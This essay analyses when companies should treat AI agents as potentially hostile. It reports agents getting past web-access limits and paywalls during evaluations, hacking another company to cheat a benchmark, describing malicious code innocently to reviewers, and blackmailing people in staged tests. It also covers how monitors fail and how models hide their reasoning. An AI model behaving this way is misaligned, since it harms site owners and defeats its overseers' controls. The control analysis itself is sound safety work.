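Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers more varied work than hacking tests, including some by Anthropic's own staff. In these cases, Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic security flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It also reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

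Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

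The behaviour resembles that of employees who borrow a colleague's account to get their work done. It would worry an employer because the agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to the job, when somebody may have put it there for a reason. The behaviour matches the less serious cases that OpenAI found among its coding agents in March.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This precaution stops the harmless evaluations as well as the risky ones, and most were presumably harmless. Researchers can build copies of websites for Claude to use instead, but that takes work, and a copy won't have all the odd forms and broken pages of the real one.

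Evaluations without internet access can do less damage, but they also provide less evidence about how a model behaves on the real internet. Anthropic learned how Claude treats real websites partly because Claude could reach them during evaluations. Similarly, if a company seals off its own agents and has no incidents for a year, it won't know whether the agents have become more trustworthy or have had no opportunity to misbehave.

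### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's investigation found that they had spent months preparing, using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* that an employee's compromised computer and an internal AI tool together made the theft possible.

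Here the harm came from hijacking, so the model's own aims don't matter. An AI tool that faithfully follows instructions is useful to a thief who has an employee's computer. Training a model to be more honest or less inclined to cheat wouldn't necessarily help. An automated approver that checks whether the user has consented to an action might not help either, if the thief is typing as the user.

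It is hard to say how much the AI tool helped the thieves. They already controlled an employee's computer, and the employee's own access might have been enough. If the tool could reach systems that the employee couldn't, then Binance had created a confused deputy, and tighter permissions on the tool might have prevented the theft or reduced it. If the tool only did faster what the employee could have done anyway, then limits on the employee's access and a second approval for large transfers mattered more.

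Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the credentials connected with the affected engineers. Binance is also spending more on AI-enabled detection and planning a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* report on the hack. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets. The remaining 2% is about $127 million.

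### Cheating at a task or turning on the operator

People disagree about what the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, who thought the word "rogue" was wrong: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." On this view, the agents were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI had asked, and went much too far.

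Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" in a limited sense. He saw no sign that the model had developed malicious goals of its own, but said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

Later evidence supports Woodward on the motive. METR and Redwood Research, which works on AI control, investigated with OpenAI's permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the activity involved about 1,200 agents. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. They believed it would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so most of the intrusion gained them nothing even by their own standards. This would be strange behaviour for agents secretly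 pursuing power and only pretending to care about the test.

Hobbhahn's point also holds up. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on. Others refused, including one that described the activity as "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of one model evidently don't all behave alike, even in similar circumstances. A company shouldn't take much comfort from the refusals, because an agent that refuses without alerting the security team leaves the others free to continue.

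Anthropic drew similar conclusions about its four incidents. Claude never stopped working on the exercise it was given, never tried to hide the evidence, and sometimes tried to end the task. No other agents were involved.

The incidents look like cheating. But the agents looked for gaps in the safeguards persistently and with considerable skill, so a company would have needed much the same barriers to contain them as it would for a hostile agent.

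The evidence about motive also has gaps. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, readers pointed out that METR and Redwood could examine only one week of activity that had begun earlier and continued afterwards. They couldn't run the unreleased model that did most of it. Because there were so many transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in the incident. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. The model that reviewed this didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive, and a second reviewing model suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents had approved.

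METR and Redwood found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans, though this finding depends largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count excludes any incidents that nobody noticed.

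Researchers could test the cheating explanation more directly by giving the same model the same access and changing the task. If the intrusions stopped once every task was solvable, or once the agent could report a task as impossible without losing points, the pressure to score well was probably the cause. If the agents kept collecting credentials that didn't affect their score, that would be evidence against the explanation. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. However, OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of this incident, and even its own researchers can't access it.

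## When the assumption of hostility is justified

Nobody can yet settle what the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do, so the case for assuming hostility can't depend on having seen it. Researchers in AI control, who want people to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm, argue instead from uncertainty and from what a company stands to lose. Their argument has four premises:

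1. A developer can't yet verify a model's aims.
2. A model that behaves well in tests may behave badly when it has a real chance to do harm.
3. A hostile act could cause a large loss.
4. Precautions that hold against a hostile model also hold against mistakes and other lesser failures.

If all four conditions are true, a company should design its safeguards as if the model were hostile, even if it thinks hostility is unlikely. It can't rule hostility out, missing it would do serious damage, and the money spent on safeguards isn't wasted if the model turns out to be sound.

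### Verifying a model's aims

Developers look for bad aims in a model's behavior during tests, the text it writes while it works, and the activity inside its network. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

As models improve, what they write reveals less about how they reason. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can work through a hard problem without writing anything down could plan a theft the same way. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring methods are new and their limits are poorly understood. Some of the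 most useful ones, it warns, could become less effective as AI develops.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. The team's main goal used to be a full account of those computations, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough yet to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. A developer who wanted proof of a model's aims would probably need something close to a full account, which neither team now treats as its main goal.

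Developers can't verify a model's aims, but that doesn't make hostile aims likely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", although he is very worried about future ones. Employers can't verify their employees' aims either, but they have long experience of how people behave with access to money and secrets. Experience with a new model may go back only a few weeks.

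Developers could test their verification by secretly training some models to have a harmful aim, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many the auditors identify. A high score over many attempts would weaken this premise considerably but not remove it, because a deliberately planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### From good conduct in tests to good conduct in use

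In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model could succeed in going rogue. Developers try to make sure that a model under test can't do serious damage, so they mostly see how it behaves on safe inputs and have to guess how it would behave on dangerous ones. They can't simply collect the missing evidence, because that would mean giving the model a real opportunity to go rogue.

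Good conduct in conversation has already failed once to carry over to work with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in staged tests. Nearly all of the models' safety training was ordinary conversation without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it left gaps when the models began to act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues think that in those gaps Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

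Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it refused to misbehave in situations like those in the tests. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct on three staged tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

That 1% was less reassuring than it looked, because training on examples so close to the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such examples. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing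 it much in general. A company that relied only on the blackmail score would have trusted Sonnet 4.5 too much.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This matched the 1% result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did best in the broader audit. In another experiment, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after they trained the model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

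Conduct can therefore carry over to quite different situations, at least when training teaches reasons as well as actions. However, the experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. Seven months later, Lindsey was gloomier, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many methods they tried, while Lindsey was describing such efforts more generally. On either account, a company should be cautious, because a good score means little until it knows how closely the training resembled the test.

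Models can also recognise tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable, and suggest studying real conversations as well. Real conversations avoid the recognition problem, but few give a model the chance to do great harm, so they don't close Carlsmith's gap.

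The premise that good conduct in a test may not carry over to real work also holds, but it applies to blackmail in a test as well.

### The size of the possible loss

The possible loss depends more on the job than on the model. AISI observes that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. An agent that drafts advertisements in a sealed workspace might embarrass the company, but the same model could empty the company's accounts if it had a live payment key.

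In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models weren't yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. They were thinking of harm to society, and far less harm can bankrupt a company. Models have also improved quickly since then. But in many jobs a model still couldn't do that much damage, and a company partly decides which jobs those are when it issues credentials.

### Where precautions against hostility miss lesser failures

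The last premise makes the argument attractive to companies that don't expect their model to act against them. It works well for barriers such as a withheld credential, which stop an agent regardless of its motives.

The assumption of hostility works less well for monitoring. A monitor designed to catch a hostile agent looks for signs of concealment, such as altered logs or data going to an unfamiliar address. An honest agent that has confused two databases hides nothing and reports that it is deleting old test data, as the engineer asked. A monitor that compares this report with the agent's instructions may find nothing wrong. Approvers and tests also have to catch the ordinary bugs that an agent introduces into code it is allowed to change.

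Even against hostile acts, a safeguard may cover only one route of attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, including the underlying model, the agent's memory, its tools and the other agents it works with. Chu argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. A company that checked every tool call but never its agents' long-term memory would probably miss an instruction planted there.

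Chu presents this as a theorem, but it holds only to the extent that the layers are separate. In practice, a block on outgoing data stops a theft whichever layer the attack began in. Chu's count of the published research is more useful to a company deciding where to look. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and by how long an attack takes to take effect, which gave 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. One person did the sorting, and it leaves out defences that companies use but haven't published, so the real gaps may be smaller.

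Precautions against a hostile agent can also cause milder failures. An agent that can't read the currency library may write its own version and get the rounding wrong. If the company tells the agent as little as possible, the agent may mistake a live database for a test one. A company therefore shouldn't assume that designing for the worst case also handles milder failures. The assumption is mostly true for limits on access, partly true for approval and monitoring, and sometimes false for secrecy.

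### The break-even test

The argument so far shows that a precaution could be worthwhile, but not whether a particular one is. A precaution pays for itself if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of a hostile act in a given year, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss the precaution prevents, and C its yearly cost. Hijackings count as hostile acts, because the attacker supplies the hostility. Dividing both sides by L × s gives the break-even probability, C / (L × s). If hostile acts are more likely than that, the precaution is worth buying.

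The precautions in the earlier example cost $2,100 a day, or $525,000 over 250 working days. If they prevent 80% of a $500 million loss, the break-even annual probability is $525,000 / $400 million, or about 0.13%. The company should buy them if it expects a hostile act more often than about once in 760 years. For a $5 million loss, the break-even probability is 13%, or about once in eight years.

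Precautions also save money by preventing ordinary mistakes. If those savings come to M a year, the break-even probability falls to (C − M) / (L × s):

| Yearly savings on mistakes | $5 million loss | $50 million loss | $500 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| $200,000 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $400,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| $525,000 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the company should take the precautions even if it is certain that its model will never turn hostile. Losing ten hours of work on 500 GPUs would cost $15,000 at the earlier prices, so preventing 35 accidents of that size a year would cover the precautions' annual cost of $525,000. But if the precautions caused $100,000 a year of new failures not included in that cost, the break-even probability for a $5 million loss would rise to about 16%.

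It is better to assess each precaution separately than as a set. For example, withholding the live payment key might cost $20,000 a year and prevent half of a $5 million loss, so it would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.8%. The other precautions together might cost $505,000 and prevent another 30%, so they would break even only at 34%. A manager who looked only at the combined break-even probability of 13% might buy the whole set or reject it, and either decision could be wrong.

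### Disputed probabilities and unlimited losses

The least reliable number in the calculation is p, the yearly probability of a hostile act, and the formula provides no way to estimate it. One engineer might put it at 1% and another at 0.01%. With a possible loss of $500 million, the first would expect the precautions to save $4 million a year and the second only $40,000.

Waiting wouldn't resolve the engineers' disagreement quickly either. The company has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a hostile act even if the first engineer is right, and a 99.9% chance if the second is. To be 95% confident that the yearly probability of a hostile act is below 0.13%, a company would need about 2,300 years without one. A thousand companies could accumulate that experience in a little over two years if their risks were independent. But many of them use the same few models, and a fault in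 shared weights could have no visible effect at any company until the same kind of opportunity triggered it. The companies would also have to be sure that they had noticed every hostile act.

The test is more useful if the company calculates the break-even probability and considers whether it can confidently put the risk below that, instead of estimating p itself. For a $5 million loss, the break-even probability of a hostile act is 13% a year. Many companies could defend a lower figure for a well-tested model with narrow access, and could then reasonably skip the more expensive precautions. For a $500 million loss, the annual break-even probability is one in 760. Developers can't verify a model's aims, and good conduct in tests may not carry over to real use, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify confidence today that the risk is that low.

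The test also fails when the possible loss is very large. With a possible loss of $1 trillion, precautions costing $525,000 break even at a probability of about one in 1.5 million, and precautions costing $50 million a year break even at one in 16,000. Almost any precaution passes, so the test no longer helps the company choose between precautions. The assumed 80% also becomes doubtful, because a model capable of causing such a loss would probably be good at getting around safeguards. At that scale, it makes more sense to set a budget, spend it on whatever prevents the most harm per dollar, and consider whether to give any agent that much access.

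A company may also count only the part of the loss that it would bear. If the company is worth $20 million and its agent could do $500 million of damage to other people, its owners can lose only $20 million. Their break-even probability is 3.3%, while the figure for everyone affected is 0.13%. If the actual probability is between the two, the company would save money by leaving out precautions that society needs. This is a stronger reason for outside rules than managers' supposed carelessness.

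### The objection that a tool has no intent

Some corporate IT administrators think it is misguided to compare an AI agent with an employee. They see an agent as automation, like a script, with no intentions of its own. They add that the worst security failures usually begin with people, and that an AI won't plug in a memory stick it found in a car park.

The assumption of hostility doesn't depend on intent, because a hijacked tool can do harm without any aims of its own. The official definitions of an insider threat don't depend on intent either. Still, intent is an odd thing to look for in a program, and the word "insider" may encourage managers to look for grievances that aren't there.

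Whether the assumption is justified depends on whether the agent will look for a way around an obstacle. An ordinary script that lacks permission stops with an error message, but agents have repeatedly found another route, even when instructed not to. If a company's agent reliably stopped like a script, cheap safeguards against accidents would be enough. The company can test this by blocking a harmless route that the agent needs and watching what it does next.

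The same IT specialists argue that a company can explicitly enforce an AI's alignment, which it can't do with a person. That is true of a fixed list of permitted actions, which the surrounding software enforces, but not of a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### The objection that control takes effort from alignment

Some people who take misalignment very seriously also criticize control. They argue that it works only while models are weak enough to contain. It doesn't improve a model's aims, and the researchers who build safeguards could have been working on that instead. A developer with good safeguards may also feel safe enough to train a stronger model before anyone knows how to align it.

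Most companies don't face this trade-off. A software firm that buys its model from a supplier doesn't do alignment research, so an engineer who withholds the live payment key isn't taking time away from learning how to train better models.

Work on catching misconduct does compete with other research for developers' time. Lindsey's team has spent more time investigating incidents and finding ways to catch misconduct, and less on its earlier goal of fully understanding networks. But this work can also contribute to alignment, because researchers can hardly correct misconduct that nobody has noticed. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the failures it found led to the training changes that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

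Developers can spoil this exchange by training a model directly against their monitor. If they punish a model whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning and keep misbehaving, which would make the monitor less useful. It is safer to use the monitor's findings to identify the cause of the misconduct, correct the training that produced it, and keep some tests out of training altogether.

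The criticism is strongest when it concerns the speed of development. If better safeguards mainly lead developers to build stronger models sooner, even very effective control work could leave everyone less safe. Whether it does depends on what developers would do without the safeguards. If they would go ahead anyway because of competition, the safeguards are clearly worth having.

### The objection that distrust may wrong the model or spoil cooperation

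Some models may one day have interests that matter morally, and a few philosophers think they already might. If so, constant surveillance, confinement and staged temptation might wrong them. Employees at banks and nuclear sites accept similar treatment, but they applied for the job, receive a salary and can resign.

The worry about harming the model is much more serious for some precautions than for others. Withholding the payment system key from an agent assigned to fix a test seems unlikely to harm it. Human employees work under such limits every day without being wronged. Tests that rely on deception raise a harder question, especially those that convince a model it is about to be replaced. If a simple staged theft with fake credentials would provide the same information, a developer has reason to prefer it.

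There is also a practical version of the objection that doesn't require models to have interests, which is that treating a model as an enemy might make it behave like one. Kutasov and colleagues provide some indirect support. If Claude misbehaved because the test resembled the opening of a dramatic story, instructions full of suspicion might have the same effect. Some of their training stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, and adding such stories reduced misconduct further. Nobody has shown that ordinary limits on access increase misconduct.

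A company can respond to both versions with small changes. It can describe monitoring in neutral words, avoid lying to the agent except where a test requires it, and give the agent a way to report that a task is impossible or seems wrong. The last of these also improves security, because an agent that can stop without penalty has less reason to cheat. None of these changes requires giving the agent more access. If a model's interests ever conflicted more sharply with a company's safety, the company would need to understand those interests better than anyone does now.

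### The objection that precautions give false comfort

Precautions that contain today's models may fail against much more capable ones. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motives. Controlling its options depends on people anticipating what it could do, and a model that understands the company's systems better than the engineers do may have options they never considered.

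In the break-even test, s can therefore fall while p and L rise. If a new model reduced the share of loss prevented from 80% to 20%, the same precautions would break even for a $500 million loss at a probability of about 0.5% instead of 0.13%. The company would get a quarter of the protection for the same money when it probably needed more. It might not know this, because s comes from tests on the previous model.

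False comfort can do damage even if the precautions work as well as before, because a company that has installed them may feel safe giving its agents more access. If the precautions prevent 80% of the loss but the added access lets the agents do five times as much damage, the company's expected loss is the same as it was without the precautions, and it also bears their cost.

Today's agents still need safeguards, because safeguards that a future agent could defeat can still stop present ones. But any estimate of s will go out of date, so after each upgrade the company would repeat its staged attacks, preferably with attackers who know how the safeguards work, and use the new figure in the test. If s falls sharply, reducing the agent's access will probably help more than adding another monitor of the same kind.

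### When to apply the assumption

Companies and governments could use several rules to decide which agents to treat as hostile. The rules give very different results for three agents: one that drafts advertisements in a sealed workspace, one that edits a company's payments code, and one that does research inside an AI developer and can access the weights of unreleased models.

| Apply the assumption | Advertising agent | Payments agent | Research agent |
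|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Full precautions | Full precautions | Full precautions |
| According to access and stakes | A sealed workspace and little else | Full precautions | The strictest available |
| Above a capability threshold | Full precautions if the model is strong | Full precautions if the model is strong | Full precautions if the model is strong |
| After evidence of misconduct | None until something happens | None until something happens | None until something happens |

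Nadella's advice to assume from the start that a model is compromised comes closest to always assuming hostility. The rule is easy to follow, and nobody has to judge a model's character or predict how its job will change. But a company that follows it spends as much on guarding against the advertising agent as against the payments agent. If the advertising agent could do at most $20,000 of damage, and the company estimates a 10% chance of that each year, precautions that prevent 80% of the expected loss are worth $1,600 a year. Engineers who have to approve every headline will also have less patience for approving refunds.

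A rule based on access and stakes avoids this waste. Pistillo and colleagues in effect recommend such a rule, since they want the US government to treat models as insider risks in high-stakes settings such as classified networks. A company can apply it without knowing the model's aims, by listing what each agent's credentials would let it do and estimating the worst result. But agents can often reach more than the list shows, for example through a build system that holds a live key, and their access tends to grow. The company therefore has to trace indirect routes, and to count the combined access of all the model's copies if they might fail together.

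Capability thresholds appeal more to developers, who measure their models' abilities anyway. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI required monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold makes sense for precautions that are needed only against a skilled opponent, such as checks for concealed messages. As a general rule, it leaves a serious gap, because a weak model with a live payment key can still be tricked into using the key. Companies that buy their models would also have to rely on the developer's tests to know whether a model meets the threshold.

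Presuming a model innocent until there is evidence of misconduct is reasonable when the possible losses are small and reversible. When they are large, this means that the first incident, perhaps the $500 million one, happens without any precautions. It also depends on somebody noticing the misconduct, which is unlikely without monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models without waiting for such evidence, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that covers the company's own internal traffic. Probes that read models' internal activity form the first layer, and a reviewing model forms the second. Software agents then investigate further before people respond.

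Evidence of misconduct is still a good reason to tighten precautions. Pistillo and colleagues want each agency to define in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access, and to have procedures ready for containing such a model, revoking its permissions and formally reviewing the case. Deciding beforehand matters because a manager with a deadline will be tempted to explain away the first warning. The disqualification should apply to every copy of the model.

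These rules work better together than alone. The company should use access and stakes to decide which agents to treat as potentially hostile, because it can see and control both. A model's capability should determine how much the company relies on each safeguard and when it retests that safeguard. The company should tighten limits as soon as a model misbehaves, but relax them only slowly in response to a clean record, and hardly at all where the possible loss is very large.

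A developer that estimates its own risk has competitors to keep up with and may bear only part of the loss, so it can easily get L and s wrong in its own favour. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how well it can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators could check the estimates of L and s, but they would have no better way than the developer to measure p.

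An ordinary company can do something similar on a small scale by asking someone outside the team that benefits from an agent to estimate the worst the agent could do. That person should repeat the estimate whenever the agent gets a new credential, because an agent that began by drafting advertisements may be able to publish them on the company's website six months later.
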